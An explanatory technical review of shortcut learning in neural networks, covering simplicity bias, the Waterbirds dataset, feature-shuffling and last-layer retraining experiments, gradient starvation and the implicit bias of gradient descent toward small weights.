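# Simplicity bias, shortcut learning and the effect of stronger regularization

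## Shortcuts, simplicity and regularization

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model predicts its training labels from a pattern that merely accompanies them, then makes errors when that pattern stops holding. Most of the known cases involve neural networks, which turn an input into a prediction through layers of adjustable numbers called weights. One common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of a training procedure to settle on simple functions among those that fit the data. If the accidental pattern is simpler than the intended one, training tends to find the accidental one. Designers also deliberately push toward simplicity through regularization, which is anything they add to training to restrain the fitted model. It is not obvious whether regularization makes shortcuts more or less likely.

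### Birds and their backgrounds

The Waterbirds dataset has become a standard example of shortcut learning. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) described it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photo collection, pasted them onto landscapes from another, and trained networks to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, from landbirds. In the training images, they put 95% of the waterbirds in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

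The shape of the bird is a core feature because it determines the label and keeps predicting it when conditions change. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and does well on the training distribution, such as "if there is water behind the bird, it is a waterbird". This rule correctly labels about 95% of the training images without using any information about birds. The other 5%, roughly 240 images, are the minority examples, in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, note that many authors treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as near-synonyms, but it helps to distinguish the spurious feature, which is a property of the image, from the shortcut, which is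 a rule in the model.

Sagawa and colleagues first trained a ResNet50, a widely used image network, with ordinary average-loss training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM). This method adjusts the network's weights to minimize the mean loss over all training examples, where the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. The network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images. The test images fall into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and accuracy on the group the model handled worst, called worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%, not far above chance. The average hides this problem because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the minority groups are tiny.

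The same network labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It was overparameterized, meaning it had enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes such models as "memorizing" the minority examples, meaning they fit them through patterns that do not carry over to new images of the same kind. Training accuracy therefore does not reveal this failure. Many different functions fit the training data perfectly, and which one the network learns depends on the tendencies of the training procedure.

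The term "shortcut learning" appeared a few months after the dataset. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to group problems that researchers had been studying under separate names, including dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner). They define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder testing conditions. Their examples include a classifier that recognized cows on grass but missed them on beaches, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the X-ray, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

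Their smallest example shows why such rules escape notice. They trained a network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location, and it learned location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes around. Testing on new data from the same source reveals overfitting, where a model fits accidents of its training sample, but a shortcut shows up only when the source changes.

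### What counts as simple

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks learn the easiest solution available, and that how easy a solution is depends jointly on the architecture, data, loss function and optimizer. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), a later paper on causal reasoning, credits them with coining the term "shortcut learning" and credits *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) with tracing the phenomenon to simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues complained that earlier work had left "simple" vague. Several exact measures of simplicity are now in use, and they can give conflicting results.

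Shah and colleagues measure how simple a feature is by counting the linear pieces that a decision boundary, the line dividing one label from the other, needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. For example, one cut-off on a thermometer reading is enough to separate fever from no fever, but a blood-sugar reading needs two because both very low and very high values are signs of illness.

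Another measure is the size of the weights, usually the sum of their squares. Suppose the background enters a model as +10 or −10 and the bird's shape as +1 or −1. A weight of 0.1 on the background then produces the same output as a weight of 1 on the shape, and the squared weights are 0.01 and 1. By this measure the background rule is a hundred times simpler, only because its input values are larger.

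Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a model, or a model together with the labels it fails to predict. The rule "water means waterbird" takes far fewer bits than a key that identifies birds by their bills, feet and plumage. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) bases its account of feature choice on this measure, using a two-part code for the model and the data.

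Finally, a function can count as simple if training reaches it quickly, after few examples or few steps. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, combined two image classification problems of equal size into one task. One problem was to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, and the other was to tell medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Training accuracy rose much faster on the flower problem, although it eventually reached 100% on both. They also found that the ranking of easy and hard problems changed from one type of model to another, so the speed of learning depends on the model as well as the data.

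A claim that "simplicity" favours some feature means little unless the measure is specified, because only some of these measures are closely related. Marty and colleagues estimate description length from the extra error a network accumulates before it has learned a pattern, so "short" and "quick to learn" mean nearly the same thing in their experiments. Other measures can disagree even for a linear classifier. If it has no constant term, doubling every weight quadruples the sum of squares but leaves the labels and boundary unchanged. Hermann and colleagues give a less artificial example. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller image network, on images containing a circle and a square, each of whose colours predicted the label. Either colour needs only one cut-off, so the two features are equally simple when measured by the number of linear pieces. The network nonetheless relied on the shape that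 covered more pixels, even when the other predicted the label more reliably. They call how easily a network can extract a feature its availability, as opposed to its predictivity, and suggest that availability may explain why networks use large backgrounds instead of small foreground objects.

### The bias already there and the pressure a designer adds

Average-loss training favours simple functions even when nothing in the loss rewards simplicity. Studies of untrained networks found the same preference in the architecture, though researchers had long attributed it to the optimizer. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the bias to the ReLU, a function inside the network that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues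 (2023) found that networks with a stronger simplicity bias did significantly better on simple targets, but that their advantage shrank as the targets became more complex. They also tried to strengthen the bias beyond its usual level, but could not do so to any significant degree.

Regularization is a different kind of influence, because a designer chooses it and sets its strength. Its most familiar form is the weight penalty, also known as the L2 penalty or, in linear regression, ridge. Training then minimizes

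$$J(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\ell$ is the loss on one of them, $w_j$ are the weights and $\lambda$ is the price of weight. At $\lambda = 0$ this is average-loss training. With a small $\lambda$, an overparameterized model can still fit nearly everything, but it does so with smaller weights. As $\lambda$ rises, some training examples no longer repay the weight it takes to fit them, and the model leaves them wrong. In the limit every weight goes to zero and the prediction stops depending on the input.

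The two bird rules above show how this can change the choice of feature. Suppose that relying on the background, with its weight of 0.1, gives a mean loss 0.05 higher than relying on the shape, with its weight of 1. The penalties differ by $0.99\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the background rule saves about 0.01 in penalty, which does not make up for its extra loss, and the shape rule has the lower total. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the saving is about 0.1 and the background rule comes out cheaper. If the shape were the feature with the larger numbers, no value of $\lambda$ would favour the background. (A real model can mix the two features, which makes the change gradual.)

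Practitioners often apply weight decay instead, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that the two procedures are equivalent for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts weights using small batches of examples. They differ for Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales each weight's step by the size of its past gradients. Adam also rescales the penalty's contribution, so it restrains weights with large gradients less. AdamW, the variant the paper proposed, rescales the gradient of the loss but not the decay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives $\lambda = 0.1$ as typical for training large language models with AdamW, while the default penalty for ResNet50 is 0.0001. Because of AdamW's rescaling, the two numbers are not directly comparable as measures of regularization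 strength.

### Why simplicity is usually welcome

The classical argument for simplicity is that training labels contain noise, and a sufficiently flexible model can fit all of it and then predict badly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the theory behind this intuition, which concerns whole classes of models, such as all straight-line boundaries or all polynomial ones. The capacity of a class is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite and there is enough data, then with high probability every model in the class has a training error close to its true error. The guarantee is stronger when the capacity is lower. The theory also supports explicit regularization, which trades some fit for a simpler class. However, if a class is too simple, even its best member predicts poorly.

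Large neural networks do not fit this picture. Their capacity is so great that the guarantees become uninformative, and they fit the training data perfectly, yet they still predict well on new data. Simplicity bias seemed to explain why. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends a flexible class of models with "a soft preference for simpler solutions that are consistent with the data", and argues that established mathematical bounds already explain the success of such models. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt explanations that appeal to simplicity. They argue that low norm and short description are properties of individual models, and that no theorem ties these properties to good generalization as theorems do for the capacity of model classes, so calling a model simple does not explain why it generalizes. Even if Wilson is right, a preference for simplicity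 helps only where simple functions suit the task. Teney and colleagues tested that condition by learning new activation functions for each dataset. They gained almost nothing over ReLUs on image classification, but got better results from more complex functions on tabular data, regression tasks and some shortcut problems.

This theory doesn't cover a bird on the wrong background, because the classical guarantee assumes that training examples and new examples come from the same distribution. On new pictures with the same 95-to-5 mix, the background rule is still right 95% of the time. A preference for simplicity can thus prevent overfitting and produce a shortcut in the same model. Researchers were slow to notice this, in part because of the problems they studied. Shah and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had praised simplicity bias in settings where every predictive feature was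 simple, so there was no complex feature for a network to miss. When they tested networks on synthetic slabs of points and on paired images of digits and objects, the networks ignored the complex features. More surprisingly, this hurt accuracy on some of the synthetic data even when the distribution stayed the same, which is where simplicity was supposed to help. Accuracy fell because the simplest feature was also the less reliable one.

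Does simplicity bias cause shortcuts, or are lopsided data enough to explain them? A separate question is whether more pressure toward simplicity makes models rely on shortcuts more.

A toy model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows why it is hard to separate the effects of a spurious feature's ease and of dataset imbalance using natural images. Each example consists of two numbers, a core feature $\beta_c y$ and a spurious feature $\beta_s a$. The label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ are each +1 or −1, and they agree in a fraction $\alpha$ of examples. In a linear model trained by gradient descent, the spurious feature dominates when $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$. At the Waterbirds proportion, $\alpha = 0.95$, the background dominates if it is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the bird's shape. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the spurious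 feature cannot dominate however strong it is. Ease and imbalance multiply in this condition, and natural datasets usually have some of both.

Even if the answer to the first question is yes, the second remains open. A heavier weight penalty favours whichever feature needs less weight, and that need not be the spurious one. It also penalizes memorizing minority examples more strongly. The model may then fail to fit the 56 waterbirds on land because doing so would add too much to the penalty, or, if the loss counts them heavily enough, it may have to learn a rule that covers them.

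## Evidence that networks choose the simplest predictive feature

In controlled experiments, neural networks often base their predictions entirely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, even when more complex features predict it equally well or better. A network may still have learned the complex feature but given it little influence on the output, and this seems to happen on several standard datasets.

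In natural datasets, some features predict the label better than others, which makes it hard to tell whether a network prefers a feature because it is easier to learn. Researchers therefore built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly, so that only the network's own bias could favour one of them.

### Shuffling one feature at a time

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which each feature was a single number, and they controlled how it related to the label. For a linear feature, examples with one label have values between 0.1 and 1, and examples with the other have values between −1 and −0.1, so one cut-off at zero separates them. For a k-slab feature, the two labels alternate across k separate bands of values, so a 5-slab feature needs four cut-offs and a 7-slab feature needs six. A blood-sugar reading that signals illness at both extremes is a 3-slab feature. Each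 example in their main dataset had 50 features, one linear and 49 5-slab. They then rotated the data at random so that no single input to the network carried a feature by itself.

To find out which features a trained network used, they broke the link between a feature and the label in the test data. They replaced the feature's value in each example with the value from another, randomly chosen example, and left the other features alone. For a set of features $S$, the randomized accuracy of a classifier $f$ is

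$$\Pr\left[f(\tilde{x}_S,\, x_{S^c}) = y\right],$$

where $x_{S^c}$ are the remaining features of an example with label $y$, and $\tilde{x}_S$ comes from a different example. If the classifier relies only on $S$, this accuracy falls to chance. If it makes no use of $S$, nothing changes. Shuffling also keeps each feature's values in their usual range, so a drop in accuracy is not just a reaction to strange numbers.

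Shah and colleagues reported AUC, which measures how well a model's outputs rank one label above the other. Here, 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is chance. Shuffling the linear feature lowered the AUC to 0.50, while shuffling all 49 slab features at once left it at 1.00. It also stayed at 1.00 when they shuffled 249 slab features in a larger version of the dataset. Shuffling the slabs barely changed the distribution of the network's raw outputs, so its confidence stayed the same too. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way.

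These networks were able to learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature and trained on the same number of examples, accuracy reached 100%, so the networks had ignored the slabs because the linear feature was present. The networks favored the simplest feature even when no feature was linear. On a dataset with one 5-slab feature and many 7-slab features, they relied only on the 5-slab feature.

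Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many noise coordinates. After training, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab feature by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates. The slab weights hardly move from their random starting values. This holds even if the linear feature separates the two labels by a much smaller margin than the slab feature does.

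To test more realistic data than slabs, the same team made images by stacking a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection on top of a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Zeros were always paired with automobiles, and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks, including ResNet50, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and shuffling the photographs had no visible effect on their outputs. Yet the networks could have used the photographs, because GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy at telling automobiles from trucks without any digits.

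Relying on the digit doesn't lower accuracy on new images from the same source, but relying on the linear feature did lower accuracy on a noisy version of the slab data. In this version, 10% of the examples had a linear value drawn at random from between −0.1 and 0.1, unrelated to the label. Guessing gets half of those right, so the linear feature supports at most 95% accuracy, while every 7-slab feature still supported 100%. Six fully connected networks of different sizes nonetheless scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. Shuffling the slabs left their accuracy about the same, while shuffling the linear feature reduced it to 49.8%. The same networks reached 100% when trained on the slabs alone, so adding a simple but less reliable feature lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points.

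Training accuracy in this experiment was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the linear feature alone would allow. The networks had therefore fitted most of the ambiguous training examples, but what they learned from them did not generalize to new ones, much as the Waterbirds network fitted its 56 waterbirds on land. Imbalance in the data cannot explain the result, because these data favour the complex features.

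### Which cue wins

Shah and colleagues decided in advance which feature was simple. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues instead trained networks on images with several equally predictive cues and measured which cue each network used. For example, one label might appear only with small red squares, another with medium-sized green ellipses, and another with large blue triangles. A network's prediction for a large red ellipse then shows which cue it used, because the size, colour and shape each match a different label. Scimeca and colleagues scored each network on all combinations of the cues, including those seen in training. A network that uses only colour would be right every time if colour defines the correct answer, and a third of the time if size or shape does.

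On drawings of this kind, with colour, scale, shape and orientation as the four cues, the networks relied on colour far more than on the others. A plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer used it almost exclusively, while a small ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking hardly changed over ten training runs from different random starting weights. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour from the predictive cues, scale took its place.

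They then estimated how complex each cue was by searching for the smallest version of the ResNet that could learn to label images by that cue with under 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough to learn orientation. This order exactly matches the ResNet's order of preference. A random ranking of four cues would match one time in 24, so the agreement is only suggestive. The parameter counts also measure complexity for just one family of networks.

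Another experiment by Scimeca and colleagues gave nearly the same order. They took networks that already relied on a chosen cue, disturbed the weights, and retrained the networks on the ambiguous images. Networks that relied on colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while the others shifted toward colour as the disturbance grew. Reliance on shape survived larger disturbances than reliance on scale, which is the reverse of the complexity ranking. They attribute the overall pattern to simple functions occupying more of the space of possible weights.

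Results on photographs of faces were less clear. When ethnicity, gender and age were equally predictive, networks favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on images where all the cues agreed, so Scimeca and colleagues suspected that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled. Such tests on natural images are generally limited in this way, because they can compare only the features that the experimenters thought to vary. The ranking is also troubling because it suggests that a network may rely on a person's ethnicity when another cue would predict equally well.

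### When the simple feature leaves the label open

In the digit-and-photograph images of Shah and colleagues, the digit alone determined the label. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) studied images in which the digit only partly determined it. The label was the kind of photograph, and each digit appeared with two kinds. The digit 1, for instance, appeared only with automobiles and cats. A network could use the digit to narrow the label to two options, but it needed the photograph to choose between them.

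The trained network used both the digit and the photograph. On test images that combined digits and photographs freely, it labelled 99.73% of the images with a 1 as either automobile or cat. When the photograph behind a 1 showed a dog, the network predicted "cat" 99.00% of the time. Its overall accuracy was only 49.24%, against 87.75% for a network trained on the photographs alone, but it still told vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time, which it could not have done from the digit.

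So networks can neglect complex features only partially. The network used the photograph to choose among the labels that the digit allowed, but followed the digit when the two conflicted. When Du reversed the roles, so that the digit determined the label and the photograph only narrowed it down, predictions followed the digit 99.24% of the time. Du cautions that such a strict hierarchy may be hard to observe outside synthetic data.

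### What would show that simplicity is the cause

Shuffling a feature shows that a trained network depends on it, and removing the linear feature shows that its presence kept the network from using the slabs. Neither experiment isolates simplicity as the reason. Handwritten digits differ from photographs of trucks in contrast and variety, as well as in the number of cut-offs needed to classify them, and networks can prefer one of two equally simple colour cues because it covers more pixels. On more natural datasets, Hermann and colleagues found that standard image networks relied on non-core features more than the statistics of the data alone would justify, which is evidence of a bias in the networks but does not identify the bias.

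A more direct test keeps the data fixed and changes the bias. Teney and colleagues did this by changing only the network's activation function, which is usually a ReLU and which they consider largely responsible for simplicity bias. They replaced the ReLU with a function made of short straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. They trained a small network with this function held fixed, altered the function to reduce the network's error on separate validation images, and then repeated the process with fresh weights.

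Teney and colleagues applied the method to collages of an MNIST digit and a CIFAR photograph, this time with ten labels. In the training images, both tiles predicted the label. A network with ReLUs did no better than chance (10%) on test images where only the photograph was informative. They then produced two new activation functions, one using validation images with an informative photograph and a random digit, and the other using the reverse. In networks trained on the same collages, the first function shifted reliance toward the photograph and the second shifted it toward the digit.

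The training images were the same throughout, so the data alone do not determine which feature a network uses. The architecture also matters, and this result is the best causal evidence in this group of studies. It is weaker evidence about simplicity itself, because the outer loop selected each activation function for the tile it favoured, not for the complexity of what the network went on to learn. Some other property of the activation function could therefore explain part of the result.

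The shift was also incomplete, because accuracy from the photograph stayed below that of a network trained on images where only the photograph was informative. With enough training steps, the network came to rely mostly on the simple features again, so the result depended on stopping early. The networks had a single hidden layer of 32 units, and the clearest results also required a limit on the size of each layer's weights. This is not yet a remedy for shortcuts, because someone has to know which tile to favour before building the validation images.

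### Learned but little used

The shuffling test measures only a network's output. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, also examined what the network computes just before the output. Most image classifiers have many layers that turn the picture into a list of numbers, followed by a last layer that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Some of those numbers could describe the bird quite well but have little effect on the output, because the last layer gives more weight to the numbers that describe the background.

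To check this, they trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey. With the usual 95% match between bird and background in training, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary images and 93.7% on grey ones. With a 100% match, which left no minority examples in the training data, accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary images and 94% on grey ones. The shortcut networks could thus classify birds on grey nearly as well as a network trained only on such images, which scored 95.5%.

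Their remedy, which they call deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set of images in which every group is equally common, so that the background no longer predicts the label.

The last step is logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with a penalty that lets it drop unneeded features. Kirichenko and colleagues built balanced sets from the validation data by keeping every example of the smallest group and drawing equally many from each of the others. They averaged the weights learned from ten such sets. The table gives their results, in per cent, for two image datasets and two text datasets.

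| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Worst group: ordinary → retrained | Average: ordinary → retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Groups the comment mentions | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

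The gains are large on images for such a small change, though smaller on text, and they came from features that the network already had. For these datasets, it is therefore more accurate to say that the network recognizes the bird but gives the background too much weight than to say that it ignores the bird. The method needs balanced data, so somebody must already have identified the spurious feature.

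The Waterbirds network may have learned about birds during its earlier training on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, so Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the analysis without pretraining. Each new image placed a digit from an easy pair above something harder: a digit from another pair, an item of clothing, or one of the automobiles and trucks that Shah and colleagues had used. When the easy digit matched the label in every training example, worst-group accuracy was 0%, in line with the earlier findings. But a new linear classifier trained on the network's internal features could still recover the harder digits and the clothing with high accuracy, though not the automobiles and trucks. When the easy digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of examples, the classifier could recover the harder feature in all three datasets, with accuracy close to that of a network trained on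 that feature alone.

The two sets of results are compatible, as Kirichenko and colleagues note. Shah and colleagues tested outputs in the hardest case, where the simple and core features match perfectly in the training data. If the features disagree in even one in a hundred examples, the network seems to learn the core feature, though its final prediction may still underuse it.

Retraining the last layer recovers much less if there are no contradicting examples and the gap in complexity is wide. When Du retrained the last layer of the network that used digits to narrow down the label, accuracy rose from 49.24% to 68.12%, well short of the 87.75% reached with the photographs alone. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) suggests that the early parts of a network mostly encode the spurious feature, while later parts are mostly responsible for losing the core one.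 Some information about the core feature is therefore lost before the last layer, so retraining that layer can't recover it.

Theory gives some support to this picture. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on data with a core feature that depends jointly on two inputs, neither useful alone, and a spurious feature that needs only a straight-line boundary. The spurious feature competes with the core feature during training and eventually suppresses it, and it always dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, showed that the bias grows stronger late in training on similar data. Their experiments on stacked digits and photographs supported the idea that features from the middle of training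 transfer better to new tasks, which fits the need for early stopping in the activation-function experiment.

On natural images, too, the last layer only partly explains which features a network relies on. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture, while people use shape. On images whose shape and texture conflict, Kirichenko and colleagues raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images without the usual textures. Training an entire network on those images raised the share to 81.4%.

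### Large pretrained models

Most of the networks discussed so far are tiny by current standards and learned one narrow task. Large language and vision models first train on enormous, varied datasets, and it is less clear what counts as a shortcut for them or which features are easy for them to learn.

Vision-language models also make errors based on spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,364 multiple-choice questions about images, covering 124 types of spurious correlation. Of the 15 vision-language models tested, all from mid-2025 or before, the best scored 37.1%. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples that emphasized spurious correlations raised accuracy to 78.40%, and the improvement apparently extended to types that were absent from the fine-tuning data. However, the questions began as errors by one model, GPT-4o, and the benchmark kept only those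 that spurious correlations seemed to explain. This selection partly accounts for the low scores, which don't measure how often such models use shortcuts in ordinary work.

*Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides a more informative test because it compares the same model before and after fine-tuning. The model answers questions about video clips. Fine-tuning can teach it which answers usually go with which questions, a shortcut that requires no video. The study measured accuracy with the full input and with the text alone. On SSv2, the dataset used for fine-tuning, the gap between the two widened, so the model seemed to be using the video more there than before.

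On another dataset, Perception Test, fine-tuning left accuracy with the full input at 61.1% but raised text-only accuracy from 21.3% to 38.3%. The advantage of having the video therefore shrank from 39.8 points to 22.8, and the study concludes that the shortcut displaced much of the model's use of the video. I am less sure, because the model may have kept using the video as before and only become better at guessing without it.

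 Pairing questions with the wrong videos, in the way that Shah and colleagues shuffled features, would help to tell these possibilities apart.

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found signs that shortcuts in language models can be separated from the rest of what the models learn in fine-tuning. For three instruction-tuned models, they computed the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning, split it into components, and deleted the smallest ones. On CivilComments, this cut the accuracy gap associated with the spurious feature by up to a factor of five and lowered overall accuracy by less than two points. Neither deleting other components nor restricting the size of the update during training explained the effect. Like last-layer retraining, the method needs no new training of the main network. Sun and Troitskii call their evidence preliminary.

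Other fine-tuned language models hardly used the available shortcut. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of how well models simulate different groups' susceptibility to misinformation, removed or altered shortcut features and counted how many predicted labels changed. On one dataset, almost no labels changed for Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with only the final classifier trained. The most notable exception was a fully fine-tuned Qwen model on another dataset, where about 11% of the labels changed, compared with none when only its final classifier was trained.

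Pretraining may also reverse which feature is easy. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which several features could each explain the labels of the examples in a prompt, much as in the ambiguous images of Scimeca and colleagues. GPT models tended to label a text by its sentiment rather than by whether it contained particular words. For an untrained network, spotting a word would be far simpler than judging sentiment, but these models had already learned to judge sentiment during pretraining.

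## Why training prefers the easy feature even without a penalty

The preference for simple functions comes partly from the architecture, as the activation-function experiments showed, and partly from gradient descent. Once a network fits the training examples using an easy feature, the gradient can become too small for it to learn a harder one. Gradient descent also tends toward classifiers with small weights, and the directions in which the data vary most have the largest effect on the fit. The proofs of these effects mostly cover linear models or very wide networks, and they rely on different assumptions.

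### How an easy feature uses up the gradient

Most classifiers train on the logistic loss or on cross-entropy, its version for many labels. For a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and a model output $f(x)$, the margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. The loss on one example and its downward slope are

$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad -\frac{d\ell}{dm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

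In a linear model, a training step moves the weights in proportion to the sum of $y_i x_i / (1+e^{m_i})$ over the examples. The factor $1/(1+e^{m_i})$, the size of the loss's slope, determines how much each example counts. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.02 at a margin of 3.9 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Once the model uses one feature to classify an example correctly and confidently, that example contributes almost nothing to learning other features.

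Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 20 of them minority examples, and the core feature equals the label. At the start every margin is 0, so each example contributes 0.5 to the pull on the core feature's weight, for a total of 500. Suppose also that the spurious feature has much larger input values, and that training fits it while the core weight is still near zero. The spurious weight stops growing when the margin reaches about 3.9 on the 980 majority examples and −3.9 on the minority examples. Each majority example then contributes 0.02 to the pull on the core weight, and each minority example contributes 0.98. The total pull has fallen to 19.6 + 19.6 = 39.2, about 8% of its initial value, and half of it comes from the 20 minority examples.

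*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It considered features that differ in frequency, and showed that the most common ones slow the learning of the rarest. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features that differ in strength. They proved that if two features occur in the same examples, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one:

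$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d s_1^2} < 0,$$

where $s_1$ is the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ is the final response to the weaker. The proof assumes two labels, a slight overlap between two features, and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. It also includes a small weight penalty, which gives training a definite end point.

In a small experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the crescents, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. The curve did not return with longer training, weight decay, dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) or the Adam optimizer.

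They also repeat a thought experiment about a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network can get every move in the book right by following the arrows, and once it does, training on the book no longer pushes it to learn chess. They think the harm comes from failing to learn chess, not from learning to follow the arrows. If new games had arrows too, starvation might help by keeping the network from fitting weaker patterns that appear in the sample only by chance.

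### Does the core feature catch up?

In the example with 1,000 points, the pull on the core weight is small but not zero, so learning order alone does not determine what the network finally relies on. The condition $\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c$ from the toy model of *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* has the same limitation, because it compares how fast the spurious and core features grow at the start of training, and the proof covers only that stage. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) describes a similar sequence for strongly unbalanced data, where gradient descent on all the data at first follows nearly the same path as gradient descent on the majority alone, and improves the minority features only later.

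*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* follows a nonlinear network further into training. The weights on the spurious feature grow exponentially fast at first. They produce large margins on majority examples, which slow all further learning while the core feature is still weak. As the number of inputs increases, accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples, even with enough data for the network to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent. The proof for the later stage requires the share of minority examples to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs increases. Preliminary evidence suggests that if the share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the core feature but also keeps the spurious one.

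The amount of randomness in training also affects which feature a network relies on. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label. The networks learned colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it. From their analysis, they conclude that gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut and that small-batch training favours the core feature. However, the analysis assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, so it models how they compete more than it explains how they arise.

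Starvation is therefore strongest when minority examples are very rare or training stops early. Starvation alone does not explain a shortcut that persists once the training loss is almost zero, because by then the model has also fitted the minority examples in some way.

### Gradient descent tends toward small weights

Data are linearly separable if some weighted sum of the inputs gives the right sign for every label. On such data the logistic loss has no minimum, because doubling the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers the loss. The weights grow without limit, and only their direction affects the predicted labels. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of

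$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{for all } i.$$

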